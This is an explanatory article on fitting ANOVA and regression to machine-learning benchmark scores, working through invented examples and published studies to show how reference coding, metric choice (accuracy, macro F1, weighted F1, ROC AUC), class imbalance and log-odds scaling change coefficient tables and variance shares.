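# Using ANOVA to attribute variance in machine-learning benchmark scores to dataset factors, and reading the coefficient tables

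## How ANOVA is fitted to benchmark scores and what the output tables show

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) divides the variation in a set of measurements among the conditions under which they were taken. Machine-learning researchers apply it to scores from benchmarks, which are collections of datasets on which they train and score models under common rules. Many benchmarks test classifiers, which assign each item to one of several classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email.

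Scoring twenty classifiers on fifty datasets produces a thousand scores, which differ for several reasons. Some classifiers are better than others. Some datasets are harder or smaller, or contain very few examples of one class. The same classifier trained twice on the same data also seldom gets exactly the same score. ANOVA assigns a share of the total variation to each of these sources, while regression estimates how much a given property of the data changes the score. Both use the same underlying calculation, but their output tables look different, and a reader who confuses a number from one with a number from the other can seriously misinterpret the results.

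### One row per run, four metrics

The analyst starts from a table with one row per run, meaning one model trained and scored on one dataset or split (a division of a dataset into training and testing parts). Some columns record factors, the variables whose effect on the score the analyst wants to study. The values a factor takes are its levels, so the factor "class balance" might have the levels balanced and imbalanced. Dataset factors describe the data rather than the model, and include which dataset it is, its size, its class balance and its number of features. The remaining columns hold the scores, one column per metric, and analysts usually fit a separate ANOVA to each metric.

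Four metrics come up again and again. The simplest is accuracy:

Accuracy = items labelled correctly ÷ all items

The F1 scores need two quantities for each class i. Precision Pᵢ is the share of the items labelled i that really belong to i. Recall Rᵢ is the share of the items belonging to i that the classifier labelled i. The F1 score of the class is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low, and which counts as 0 when its denominator is 0:

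F1ᵢ = 2PᵢRᵢ ÷ (Pᵢ + Rᵢ)

Macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1ₙ) ÷ n

Weighted F1 = w₁F1₁ + w₂F1₂ + … + wₙF1ₙ, where wᵢ is the share of items that belong to class i

Macro F1 therefore gives a rare class the same weight as a common one. Weighted F1 weights each class by its frequency, and *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) groups it with accuracy for that reason. The paper also proves that weighted F1 is non-monotonic, meaning that it can fall when the classifier makes one more correct prediction. This can happen in a class that the classifier handles badly, because the extra correct prediction also raises the weight of that class.

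The fourth metric, ROC AUC, applies in its basic form to problems with two classes, positive and negative. The classifier gives each item a score, and a threshold turns scores into labels. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate (the share of positives it catches) and the false positive rate (the share of negatives it flags by mistake). The ROC curve plots the one against the other over all thresholds, and ROC AUC is the area under it. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a proof that this area equals a probability:

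ROC AUC = probability that a randomly drawn positive scores higher than a randomly drawn negative

AUC can be computed directly on a test set as the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores higher, with ties counting half. *LxCIM* (2025) notes that a classifier that guesses gets 0.5 and one that ranks every positive above every negative gets 1.

Accuracy, macro F1, weighted F1 and ROC AUC can differ widely for the same classifier. Suppose 90 of 100 items belong to class A and 10 to class B, and a useless classifier gives every item the same score and labels them all A. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its ROC AUC is 0.5. Class A has precision 0.90 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.95, while class B has an F1 of 0. Macro F1 is therefore 0.47 and weighted F1 is 0.85.

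Class proportions affect these formulas differently, which matters for anyone studying class balance as a factor. ROC AUC compares positives with negatives, so it does not depend on the number of each. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) illustrates this with two cohorts that have the same distribution of scores within each class, one with 100 positives and 100 negatives and the other with 100 positives and 1,900 negatives. ROC AUC is identical in both, but precision differs. At a threshold that catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives (rates invented for illustration), precision is 80 out of 90, or 0.89, in the first cohort and 80 out of 270, or 0.30, in the second. F1 also drops because it is calculated from precision. A coefficient for class balance can therefore be large for macro F1 and close to zero for ROC AUC even when the classifier separates the classes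 equally well.

Macro F1 is also ambiguous, because two formulas share the name. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, compared the mean of the per-class F1 scores, given above, with the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The second is never lower and can be as much as 0.5 higher. In one of their examples, a classifier gets all 100 items of one class right but only 100 of the 10,100 items of the other, and it scores 0.02 by the first formula and 0.50 by the second. They also showed that the two formulas can rank classifiers differently. The widely used library scikit-learn computes the mean of per-class scores, according to its *sklearn.metrics.f1_score* page. The choice of formula changes the response variable in an ANOVA, so two analyses of macro F1 on the same runs may disagree on which factors matter.

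### The model equation and its coefficients

An invented benchmark small enough to work by hand tests one classifier on eight datasets, two for each combination of class balance and size. The score is macro F1.

| | Small data | Large data | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.70, 0.72 (mean 0.71) | 0.80, 0.82 (mean 0.81) | 0.76 |
| Imbalanced | 0.60, 0.62 (mean 0.61) | 0.76, 0.78 (mean 0.77) | 0.69 |
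| Mean | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.725 |

Each combination of levels is a cell. The two-factor model with interaction writes every score as a sum:

yᵢⱼₖ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + (αβ)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₖ

Here yᵢⱼₖ is the macro F1 of run k at level i of class balance and level j of size. The term μ is the general level, αᵢ is the effect of class balance, and βⱼ is the effect of size. The interaction (αβ)ᵢⱼ is how much the effect of one factor changes with the level of the other. The error εᵢⱼₖ is whatever remains.

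The equation has nine unknowns (one μ, two α, two β and four interaction terms), but the benchmark supplies only four cell means. Many sets of values therefore fit equally well. For example, adding 0.05 to μ and subtracting 0.05 from both α changes none of the predictions. *From design of experiments to analysis of variance of multivariate data* (Camacho, Ezenarro and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual remedies, which constrain some of the unknowns. Reference coding sets the effect of one level of each factor to zero. Coefficient tables leave out this reference level and compare the other levels with it. Sum coding instead makes the effects of each factor add up to zero.

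With reference coding the model becomes an ordinary regression on columns of zeros and ones. Let balanced and small be the reference levels, let I equal 1 for imbalanced data and 0 otherwise, and let L equal 1 for large data and 0 otherwise:

macro F1 = b₀ + b₁·I + b₂·L + b₃·(I × L) + error

Least squares picks the four b values that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. Four coefficients can match four cell means exactly, so the fitted value in each cell is simply its mean, and the coefficients follow by substitution:

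- balanced, small: b₀ = 0.71
- imbalanced, small: b₀ + b₁ = 0.61, so b₁ = −0.10
- balanced, large: b₀ + b₂ = 0.81, so b₂ = +0.10
- imbalanced, large: b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃ = 0.77, so b₃ = +0.06

Each coefficient comes with a standard error, an estimate of how much it would vary if the benchmark were repeated with fresh datasets of the same kinds. Every run in the example lies 0.01 from its cell mean, so the squared errors add up to 8 × 0.0001 = 0.0008. Eight runs minus four coefficients leaves four degrees of freedom, the number of independent pieces of information about noise. The residual variance is therefore 0.0008 ÷ 4 = 0.0002. A mean of two runs has half that variance, 0.0001. The coefficient for imbalanced is a difference between two cell means, so its variance is 0.0002 and its standard error is the square root of 0.0002, or 0.014. The interaction involves all four cell means, so its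 variance is 0.0004 and its standard error is 0.02. Dividing a coefficient by its standard error gives its t-statistic.

| Term | Coefficient | Standard error | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.71 | 0.010 | 71 | < 0.001 |
| Imbalanced | −0.10 | 0.014 | −7.1 | 0.002 |
| Large | +0.10 | 0.014 | 7.1 | 0.002 |
| Imbalanced × large | +0.06 | 0.020 | 3.0 | 0.040 |

The coefficient in the second row, −0.10, is the effect of class imbalance on macro F1 for small datasets only, because small is the reference level of size. For large datasets, adding the interaction term gives an effect of −0.10 + 0.06 = −0.04. The average effect over the two sizes is −0.07, which the table does not list. Similarly, the row for large data gives the effect of size on balanced data only, which is +0.10. On imbalanced data, the effect of size is +0.16.

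A factor with three levels takes up two rows in the coefficient table. For example, if the levels of class balance were balanced, mildly skewed and severely skewed, the two rows would compare each kind of skew with balanced data. To compare mild with severe skew, the reader would have to subtract one coefficient from the other, and the table does not give the standard error of that difference. Numeric factors need no reference level. Their coefficient is the change in score for one unit, so the coefficient for dataset size depends on whether the analyst measured size in examples, thousands of examples or powers of ten.

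### Other codings, same fit

The analyst could equally have chosen large datasets as the reference, or used sum coding with −1 for balanced and small and +1 for imbalanced and large. The coefficients change each time:

| Coding | Intercept | Class balance | Size | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: balanced, small | 0.71 | imbalanced −0.10 | large +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Reference: balanced, large | 0.81 | imbalanced −0.04 | small −0.10 | −0.06 |
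| Reference: imbalanced, small | 0.61 | balanced +0.10 | large +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Sum coding | 0.725 | −0.035 | +0.065 | +0.015 |

The fitted values are the same in every row. For imbalanced, small data, the rows give 0.71 − 0.10, 0.81 − 0.04 − 0.10 − 0.06, 0.61 directly, and 0.725 − 0.035 − 0.065 − 0.015, all of which equal 0.61. Sum coding measures each level's distance from the overall mean. For a factor with two levels, that distance is half the gap between them, so the coefficient is −0.035 when the average effect of imbalance is −0.07.

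If the analyst does not choose a reference level, the software sets one by default. Schad, Vasishth and colleagues (2018) explain in *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* that the statistical language R sorts the levels alphabetically and takes the first as the reference. "Balanced" comes before "imbalanced" and "large" before "small", so an analyst who runs the invented benchmark through R without setting the reference levels gets the second row of the table. The coefficient for imbalanced is then −0.04 with a p-value of 0.047, whereas the hand-made table had −0.10 and 0.002 for the same data.

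Schad and colleagues explain that when a model contains an interaction, the coefficient of one factor is its effect at the point where the coding of the other factor equals zero. Under reference coding that point is the reference level, and under sum coding it is the average over levels. They simulated a two-by-two experiment with cell means of 10 and 20 at the first level of factor A, and 10 and 40 at the second. The ANOVA gave factor A an F value of 5 and p = 0.040. The regression with R's default coding gave the same factor a coefficient of exactly 0 and a p-value above 0.999, because A makes no difference at the first level of B, which is the reference level, and a difference of 20 at the second. With sum coding, the regression reproduced the ANOVA result.

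If the model leaves out the interaction, each coefficient no longer depends on the other factor's reference level. In the invented benchmark, the coefficients would be −0.07 for imbalanced and +0.13 for large, whichever size served as reference. However, the model would fit worse. It would predict 0.695 for balanced, small data, where the two runs average 0.71, and the difference would count as noise.

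### Sums of squares, F and shares of variance

The ANOVA table for the same eight runs splits the total sum of squares among the factors, the interaction and the residual. This total is 0.0462, the sum of the squared differences between each score and the overall mean of 0.725.

For class balance, the four balanced runs have a mean of 0.76 and the four imbalanced runs 0.69. Each is 0.035 from the overall mean, so the sum of squares is 8 × 0.035² = 0.0098. For size, the distance is 0.065, which gives 8 × 0.065² = 0.0338. The interaction is calculated from the differences between the actual cell means and those the two factors would produce if their effects simply added up. For balanced, small data, the additive mean is 0.76 + 0.66 − 0.725 = 0.695 and the actual mean is 0.71, a difference of 0.015. The difference is the same size in the other three cells, so the sum of squares is 8 × 0.015²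 = 0.0018. The residual sum of squares is 0.0008, as computed earlier.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p | Eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class balance | 0.0098 | 1 | 0.0098 | 49 | 0.002 | 21% |
| Size | 0.0338 | 1 | 0.0338 | 169 | < 0.001 | 73% |
| Balance × size | 0.0018 | 1 | 0.0018 | 9 | 0.040 | 4% |
| Residual | 0.0008 | 4 | 0.0002 | | | 2% |
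| Total | 0.0462 | 7 | | | | 100% |

A factor's degrees of freedom equal its number of levels minus one, and a mean square is a sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom. F is a term's mean square divided by the residual mean square. If a factor had no effect, both mean squares would estimate the same noise variance, and F would be close to 1.

For a term with one degree of freedom, F is the square of the t value if both test the same effect. This holds for the interaction, where t is 3 and F is 9. It does not hold for size, where the t value in the coefficient table is 7.1, which squares to 50, but F is 169. The t value tests the effect of size on balanced data, while F tests the effect averaged over balanced and imbalanced data, which is 0.13 with a standard error of 0.01. For class balance, the squared t value (50) and F (49) are close only by coincidence, because the two tests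 differ there too.

For a factor with more than two levels, the F test also doesn't show which levels differ or in which direction. Camacho and colleagues recommend follow-up comparisons when a term is significant, while Schad and colleagues prefer that researchers choose their comparisons in advance and build them into the factor's coding.

Eta squared is a term's share of the total sum of squares. For class balance, it is 0.0098 ÷ 0.0462 = 21%. The shares in the table add up to 100% because every cell has the same number of runs. When cells have different numbers of runs, the sums of squares overlap, and analysts have to choose which type of sum of squares to use.

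A factor's share of the variation depends on what else varies in the benchmark. In the invented benchmark's two-by-two table, class balance accounts for 21% of the variation, because including two widely different dataset sizes adds so much other variation to the total. It would account for 96% if the benchmark contained only the small datasets, and 80% if it contained only the large ones. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer on these measures, warns against comparing eta squared between studies for this reason.

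A factor's share of the variation depends on what else varies in the benchmark. If the invented benchmark contained only its small datasets, class balance would account for 96% of the variation, and with only the large ones, 80%. Its share falls to 21% in the full table because including both sizes adds so much other variation to the total. *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a primer on these measures, warns against comparing eta squared between studies for this reason.

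The primer also covers partial eta squared, which divides a term's sum of squares by that sum plus the residual sum of squares, leaving out the other factors. Statistical software often prints it under a similar name. For the interaction it is 0.0018 ÷ 0.0026 = 69%, compared with 4% for plain eta squared. Partial shares do not add up to 100%, so a table that lists 92%, 98% and 69% for three factors contains partial values.

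Eta squared also runs too high in small samples, since noise alone gives every term some sum of squares. In a table of eight runs with no real effects at all, a factor with two levels would on average still collect one seventh of the total, or 14%. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* therefore recommends corrected measures such as omega squared, which subtracts the part that noise would contribute:

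Omega squared = (sum of squares of the term − its degrees of freedom × residual mean square) ÷ (total sum of squares + residual mean square)

For class balance this gives (0.0098 − 0.0002) ÷ (0.0462 + 0.0002) = 20.7%, slightly below the uncorrected 21.2%, because the residual is small. The correction matters far more for factors with many levels, and "which dataset" is often such a factor. In an example table from Camacho and colleagues, a factor with 36 degrees of freedom accounts for 44% of the total sum of squares, but its F value is 0.99 and its p-value is 0.51. Its levels therefore differ no more than noise would produce, and its omega squared is zero. Another factor in the same table, with one degree of freedom, accounts for 7% and has p = 0.02.

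Analyses of real benchmarks add more factors to the same equation. In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) scored three language models on tests of truthfulness, social bias and similar traits while varying the prompt template, the decoding setting (how the model picks its next word) and the number of worked examples in the prompt. They fitted an ANOVA to each test with all four factors and five of the six two-way interactions. On TruthfulQA, the choice of model accounted for 25.4% of the variance (eta squared) and the three settings together for 18.7%. On ToxiGen, which concerns hate speech, the model accounted for 1.8% and the settings for 26.6%. The interactions accounted for between 41% and 54% of the variance across the tests, so the ranking of the models depended heavily on the settings. Li and colleagues treat their split between models and settings as a rough guide.

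Their design had one score per cell, averaged over five random seeds where the decoding was random. With one score per cell, a model that includes every interaction fits the data perfectly and leaves no residual, as would happen with the invented benchmark if it had four runs instead of eight. To get a residual, the analyst has to leave out some interactions, and the residual then combines noise with the effects of those interactions.

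### What a p-value means

A p-value is the probability of getting a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect were zero and the model's assumptions held. For the interaction in the invented benchmark, p = 0.040 means that if imbalance lowered scores by the same amount on small and large datasets, 4% of benchmarks would give a t value of 3 or more, or −3 or less.

A p-value of 0.04 for an interaction does not mean that there is a 4% chance of no interaction, or a 96% chance that a repeat of the benchmark would find one. Both misreadings are common. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found these misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training. In 2016 the American Statistical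 Association tried to correct them with six principles, which are listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). One is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect.

Benchmark runs are easy to repeat, so even a tiny effect can have a low p-value. If the interaction were 0.006 instead of 0.06, with the same scatter between runs but 200 independent runs per cell instead of two, the standard error would shrink to 0.002 and t would again be 3. The p-value would be even lower, about 0.003, because there are many more degrees of freedom, yet few users of the classifier would notice an effect that small. A large p-value is also poor evidence that a factor has no effect, since a benchmark with few datasets can easily miss a real one.

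A confidence interval gives more of the needed information. For the interaction of 0.06, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.116, so the data are compatible with an interaction too small to matter and with one large enough to more than cancel the drop in score from imbalance on small data. Lytsy and colleagues found that intervals reduced some interpretation errors, though readers still made many.

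Fitting the same three-term model to four metrics produces twelve tests. If all the true effects were zero and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 46%. The tests are not independent, because metrics computed from the same predictions are correlated, but the risk of a false positive remains. Bonferroni's correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would lower it to 0.004. In the invented benchmark, class balance would still be significant at that threshold, but the interaction would not.

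### Assumptions behind the standard errors

The coefficients are averages and differences of averages, and one can compute them for any table of scores. Standard errors, t, F and p-values rest on the assumption that the errors εᵢⱼₖ are roughly normal, have equal variance in every cell, and are independent.

Normality of the residuals is the least important of ANOVA's assumptions. Camacho and colleagues suggest plotting the residuals against the quantiles of a normal distribution and, if the points do not fall near a straight line, transforming the scores or using a permutation test. A permutation test shuffles the labels of the runs many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an F value at least as large as the real one. With few runs, the p-value cannot be very small. For example, there are only 70 ways to split eight runs into two groups of four, so a test of one two-level factor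 by free shuffling cannot return a p-value below 2 ÷ 70, or 0.029.

The equal-variance assumption is harder to satisfy with benchmark scores, especially when dataset size is a factor. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.04 on a test set of 100 items and about 0.004 on one of 10,000. ANOVA pools the two into a single residual variance, so standard errors are too small for comparisons among small datasets and too large for comparisons among large ones. Box plots of the residuals for each level of a factor usually show the problem.

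Violating the independence assumption does the most damage, and no transformation of the scores repairs it. The eight runs of the invented benchmark used eight different datasets. If the two runs in each cell had instead been two random seeds on one dataset, the residual would measure only how much a score changes from seed to seed, and the F values would no longer test whether imbalanced datasets in general score lower. Treating such related runs as independent is called pseudoreplication. Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology*, had a similar problem when they tested 72 ways of presenting microscope slides to the language model GPT-5. Every configuration used the same slides, and some scores came from subsets of the same model outputs. They still fitted the ANOVA and reported omega squared to see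 which design choices explained the most variation, but they left out the significance tests.

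## One factor, four metrics: class balance in deception classifiers and beyond

The coefficient for class balance can differ between metrics in both sign and size, even when the classifier behaves the same way on every dataset.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier correctly identifies 70% of positives and 90% of negatives. One test set has 500 positives and 500 negatives, and the other has 100 positives and 900 negatives.

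| | 500 and 500 | 100 and 900 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found / missed | 350 / 150 | 70 / 30 | |
| Negatives rejected / false alarms | 450 / 50 | 810 / 90 | |
| F1 of the positive class | 0.778 | 0.538 | −0.239 |
| F1 of the negative class | 0.818 | 0.931 | +0.113 |
| Accuracy | 0.800 | 0.880 | +0.08 |
| Macro F1 | 0.798 | 0.735 | −0.06 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.798 | 0.892 | +0.09 |
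| ROC AUC | same | same | 0 |

If balanced data is the reference level, the last four differences are the coefficients for "imbalanced" in four separate regressions. A reader would conclude from the accuracy table that imbalance helps and from the macro F1 table that it hurts.

Accuracy is the average of the two success rates, weighted by class size:

Accuracy = share of positives × 0.70 + share of negatives × 0.90

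Accuracy moves towards the true negative rate, 0.90, as negatives become more common. The F1 of the positive class falls because precision on positives drops from 0.875 to 0.44. Macro F1 gives that class half the weight, whereas weighted F1 gives it a tenth. ROC AUC does not depend on class balance.

The signs also depend on the classifier. If the classifier found 90% of positives and rejected only 70% of negatives, accuracy would fall from 0.80 to 0.72, weighted F1 from 0.798 to 0.775 and macro F1 from 0.798 to 0.605. In a benchmark containing both classifiers, the average effect of imbalance on accuracy would be zero, and the ANOVA would assign the whole effect to the interaction between classifier and class balance.

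In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) calculated how class balance affects the scores of a classifier that finds 80% of positives and rejects 90% of negatives. As the share of positives fell from one half to one in a thousand, accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 and F1 for the positive class fell from 0.842 to 0.016. Balanced accuracy, the average of the 80% and 90% rates, stayed at 0.85.

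They also warn that score distributions within each class rarely stay fixed in real data when the class mix changes. Models trained on few positives may learn to recognise them less well, and datasets with rare positives often differ in other ways too. This may partly explain why *FILM* (2025) lists ROC AUC among eight metrics whose bias varies with the minority class's share. An imbalance coefficient estimated from real data therefore mixes the direct effect of class balance on the metric's calculation with a change in what the models learned. The direct effect is zero only for metrics like ROC AUC.

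*Class-Imbalanced-Aware Adaptive Dataset Distillation for Scalable Pretrained Model on Credit Scoring* (2025) gives an example of the second kind. It uses regression to explain how much AUC various training strategies gain over a standard one on credit datasets. For the focal strategy, which concentrates training on hard examples, the gain was 3 to 7 percentage points larger on highly imbalanced datasets than on mildly imbalanced ones. Such an effect must come from training or from other differences between the datasets.

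### A coefficient of 1.40 on the log-odds scale

In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of research on software that classifies statements as truthful or deceptive from their wording. They pooled the accuracy of 3,653 models nested in 97 datasets and included the share of the majority class as a numeric factor.

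Their response variable is the log-odds of accuracy, also called the logit. The odds are the number of correct answers per wrong one, so an accuracy of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, 1.39. An accuracy of 0.50 has log-odds of 0. The fitted equation, without its random terms, is:

ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy)) = 1.07 + 1.40 × (majority share − 0.50)

Subtracting 0.50 makes the intercept the prediction for balanced data. The formula eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ) converts log-odds x back into an accuracy, and for the intercept it gives the pooled accuracy of 74.4%.

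| Majority share | Log-odds | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.07 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 1.21 | 77.0% | 60% |
| 0.70 | 1.35 | 79.4% | 70% |
| 0.80 | 1.49 | 81.6% | 80% |
| 0.90 | 1.63 | 83.6% | 90% |

The coefficient looks large because it gives the effect of raising the majority share from 0 to 1. With two classes, the share can only run from 0.5 to 1, so imbalance can add at most 0.70 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Raising the share by ten percentage points adds 0.14, which multiplies the odds by 1.15. This increases accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when the data start out balanced, and by 2.0 points when the share rises from 0.80 to 0.90. When the model also includes data source, label quality, classifier type and other methodological factors, the coefficient is 1.30.

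For comparison, the standard deviation of the differences between reports is 0.74 on the same scale. The effect of class balance across its full range is therefore slightly smaller than one standard deviation of the other differences between reports.

Loconte and colleagues take the result as a sign that models "underexploit" class imbalance, because as the majority class's share grows, model accuracy rises more slowly than the accuracy of always guessing that class. The fitted curve crosses this baseline at a majority share of about 0.82, above which the average model does worse than the baseline.

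As a description of accuracy, this is right. A single classifier that never adapts could produce the curve. If it recognised 86% of the majority class and 63% of the minority class, its accuracy would be about 74% on balanced data, 77% at a share of 0.60 and 84% at 0.90. Whether that counts as a weakness depends on the purpose. The classifier in the invented example also has lower accuracy on the skewed test set (0.88) than always answering "negative" (0.90), but it finds 70 of the 100 positives, while always answering "negative" finds none. A lie detector that fully exploited imbalance would call every statement truthful wherever most statements are truthful.

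The meta-analysis has no coefficient for ROC AUC or macro F1, which would help to settle the matter. Loconte and colleagues chose accuracy because it was available for 75.7% of the models, and they excluded the other 1,491. Researchers with badly skewed data have good reason to report F1 or AUC instead of accuracy, so the excluded models may well have unusual class balance.

The reported standard error of 0.02, 1/65 of the coefficient, is probably much too small. The usual equation for such data (Viechtbauer, 2024) has a random effect for each study and another for each estimate. The equation of Loconte and colleagues has random effects for reports and datasets but none for individual models. It therefore assumes that two models from the same report and dataset differ only through the listed factors and the chance selection of test items. Classifiers differ in many other ways, and the equation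 treats those differences as precise information about the coefficients.

### Why scores near 1 need care

Accuracy, F1 and AUC cannot exceed 1, but an ordinary ANOVA does not enforce that limit. Suppose a better model raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.75 on a hard dataset and from 0.90 to 0.947 on an easy one (invented numbers). On the raw scale the improvements are 0.15 and 0.047, so the ANOVA has an interaction between model and dataset. The odds of a correct answer double in both cases, from 1.5 to 3 and from 9 to 18, so on the log-odds scale the improvement is 0.69 both times and the interaction disappears. An analyst who left out the interaction and applied the raw improvement of 0.15 to the easy dataset would predict an accuracy of 1.05.

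The choice of scale depends on the question. The raw difference, 150 fewer errors against 47, is more useful for predicting the number of errors on the next thousand items, while the log-odds are better for judging whether the new model helps in the same proportion on both datasets. An interaction that appears on only one scale is weak evidence that a model suits one kind of data.

The number of percentage points that a log-odds coefficient adds or removes depends on the starting accuracy. Loconte and colleagues compared datasets in which researchers could verify who was lying with datasets whose labels were clear but unverifiable (coefficient +0.48) or inferred from indirect evidence such as court decisions (−0.35). The first coefficient is 37% larger in magnitude, but the predicted accuracies changed by nearly equal amounts, up 5.7 points and down 5.2, because the same change in log-odds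 moves accuracy less above 82% than below it.

When scores are close to the maximum, differences between models may be too small to study. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) reports that AUC for well-separated classes stayed between 0.996 and 1.000 as the share of positives fell from one in a hundred to one in a million. In an ANOVA on such scores, there is almost no variance to attribute. Converting scores to log-odds stretches the top of the scale, so going from 0.98 to 0.99, which halves the errors, is a difference of 0.70, while going from 0.50 to 0.51 is a difference of 0.04.

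The log-odds transformation does not by itself make the variance equal. With 1,000 test items, the sampling standard deviation is about 0.013 at an accuracy of 0.80 and 0.003 at 0.99. On the log-odds scale the order reverses, with standard deviations of about 0.08 and 0.32. Meta-analyses handle this by weighting each score by the inverse of its known sampling variance. An analyst of benchmark runs can do the same or check the residual plots after transforming.

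A score of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the counts of both correct answers and errors, which gives a perfect score a value of 5.3 on 100 items and 7.6 on 1,000 items. If a benchmark has many perfect scores, the size of the test set and the choice of correction will partly determine the result.

### Separate ANOVAs for F1 and AUC

Hernandez, Carrillo-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Deep Learning Model Parameters*, ran a separate ANOVA for each metric on 861 runs. Their model sorts microscope slides of breast tissue into benign, atypical and malignant. It cuts each slide into patches, scores them, and uses the highest-scoring (top) and lowest-scoring (bottom) patches to classify the slide.

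The factors are model settings, and every run used the same dataset, so the study has no dataset factors. It is useful here because it applies the same equation to the same runs twice, once with F1 and once with AUC. Hernandez and colleagues applied the log-odds transformation only to AUC, after judging that F1 met the assumptions of ANOVA without it. The variance shares below are eta squared, calculated from their sums of squares.

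| Factor | Share of variance, F1 | p, F1 | Share of variance, log-odds of AUC | p, log-odds of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the final classifier | 6.4% | < 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.15 |
| Dropout (share of neurons switched off in training) | 3.0% | < 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.51 |
| Number of top patches | 1.6% | 0.002 | 2.5% | < 0.001 |
| Number of bottom patches | 1.4% | 0.004 | 1.6% | 0.003 |
| Weight decay (penalty on large weights) | < 0.1% | 0.66 | < 0.1% | 0.41 |
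| Residual | 86% | | 94% | |

The number of layers and dropout had significant effects on F1 but not on AUC. Mean F1 fell from 0.641 with two layers to 0.604 with three, while AUC, converted back from the mean log-odds, was about 0.85 for both. The third layer apparently made the final labels worse without changing the ranking of the slides. This is plausible because, as Hernandez and colleagues point out, F1 depends on decisions near the boundary between classes, while AUC depends on the whole ranking. A researcher who looked only at AUC would have concluded that the classifier's depth doesn't matter.

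P-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are weak evidence that a factor affects two metrics differently, even though only one is below 0.05. The gap is much wider for the number of layers, which has an F value of 31.8 for F1 and 1.9 for AUC with the same degrees of freedom. Even so, all five factors together explain less than 15% of the variation in F1 and about 6% in AUC.

Hernandez and colleagues removed low-scoring runs (AUC below 0.65, F1 below 0.45) as outliers before the analysis, which also removed some of the variation. If heavy dropout makes training collapse more often, this hides part of the effect of dropout, and the F1 and AUC tables describe only the runs that worked.

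Hernandez and colleagues write that the number of bottom patches has no noticeable effect on F1, but their own table gives p = 0.004 for it, so the table is the better guide here. In a third ANOVA, on training time, weight decay was highly significant (p < 0.0001), with a difference of 1.5 seconds in 490.

### When one metric is missing for some runs

Separate ANOVAs are comparable only if they cover the same runs. In *GreenNIDS*, Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula (2026) recorded 216 runs of models that detect attacks in network traffic. They ran nine model configurations on each of twelve datasets, once to tell attacks from normal traffic and once to identify the type of attack. Three configurations were based on decision trees, three were neural networks in TensorFlow, and three were neural networks in PyTorch.

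All 216 runs have an F1 score, but only 180 have an AUC. The 36 without an AUC are all the PyTorch runs on the multiclass task. The PyTorch code didn't convert the network's raw outputs into probabilities, which the AUC function requires. Both of the benchmark's completeness checks still reported 100% because they tested only for saved files, not for every metric.

Popescu-Apreutesei and Necula did not fit an ANOVA, but anyone who fitted one to their AUC scores would have a problem because the PyTorch models have no scores on tasks with more than two classes. Suppose every model had an AUC of 0.98 on the two-class tasks and 0.90 on the others (invented numbers). The TensorFlow models would average 0.94 and the PyTorch models 0.98, an advantage of 0.04 that comes entirely from the missing scores. Adding task as a factor would remove this false advantage, but the ANOVA still could not test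 whether PyTorch models lose more than the others on tasks with more than two classes.

One safeguard is to fit the F1 model twice, on all 216 runs and on the 180 that have an AUC. If the coefficients change, a difference between the F1 and AUC tables may reflect the selection of runs.

Rare classes can drop out of the scores in a similar way. After splitting the data, the GreenNIDS code deletes any class with fewer than two training examples or no test examples, so macro F1, the metric most sensitive to rare classes, is computed without the rarest ones. Software settings can also change macro F1. Baygin and colleagues scored identical predictions with scikit-learn and got 0.667 when the library inferred the classes from the data, and 0.444 when they supplied a list that included an absent class.

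### Which metric for which question

The choice of metric should follow from what the analyst wants to know about class balance.

| Question | Metric | Effect of class mix alone |
|---|---|---|
| How many items in this dataset get the right label? | Accuracy | Moves towards the success rate on the common class |
| How good are the labels, with every class counting equally? | Macro F1 | Usually falls as one class becomes rare, through precision |
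| How good are the labels, with classes counting by frequency? | Weighted F1 | Moves towards the F1 of the common class |
| Does the classifier rank positives above negatives? | ROC AUC | None |

ROC AUC or balanced accuracy is the safest response variable for testing whether models learn less from imbalanced data, because a change in either means that the classifier itself behaves differently. However, AUC can overstate how useful a classifier will be on data with rare positives. When Baygin and colleagues cut the share of positives from 50% to 1%, AUC stayed at 0.866, but average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, fell from 0.884 to 0.354. They recommend average precision for retrieving rare positives.

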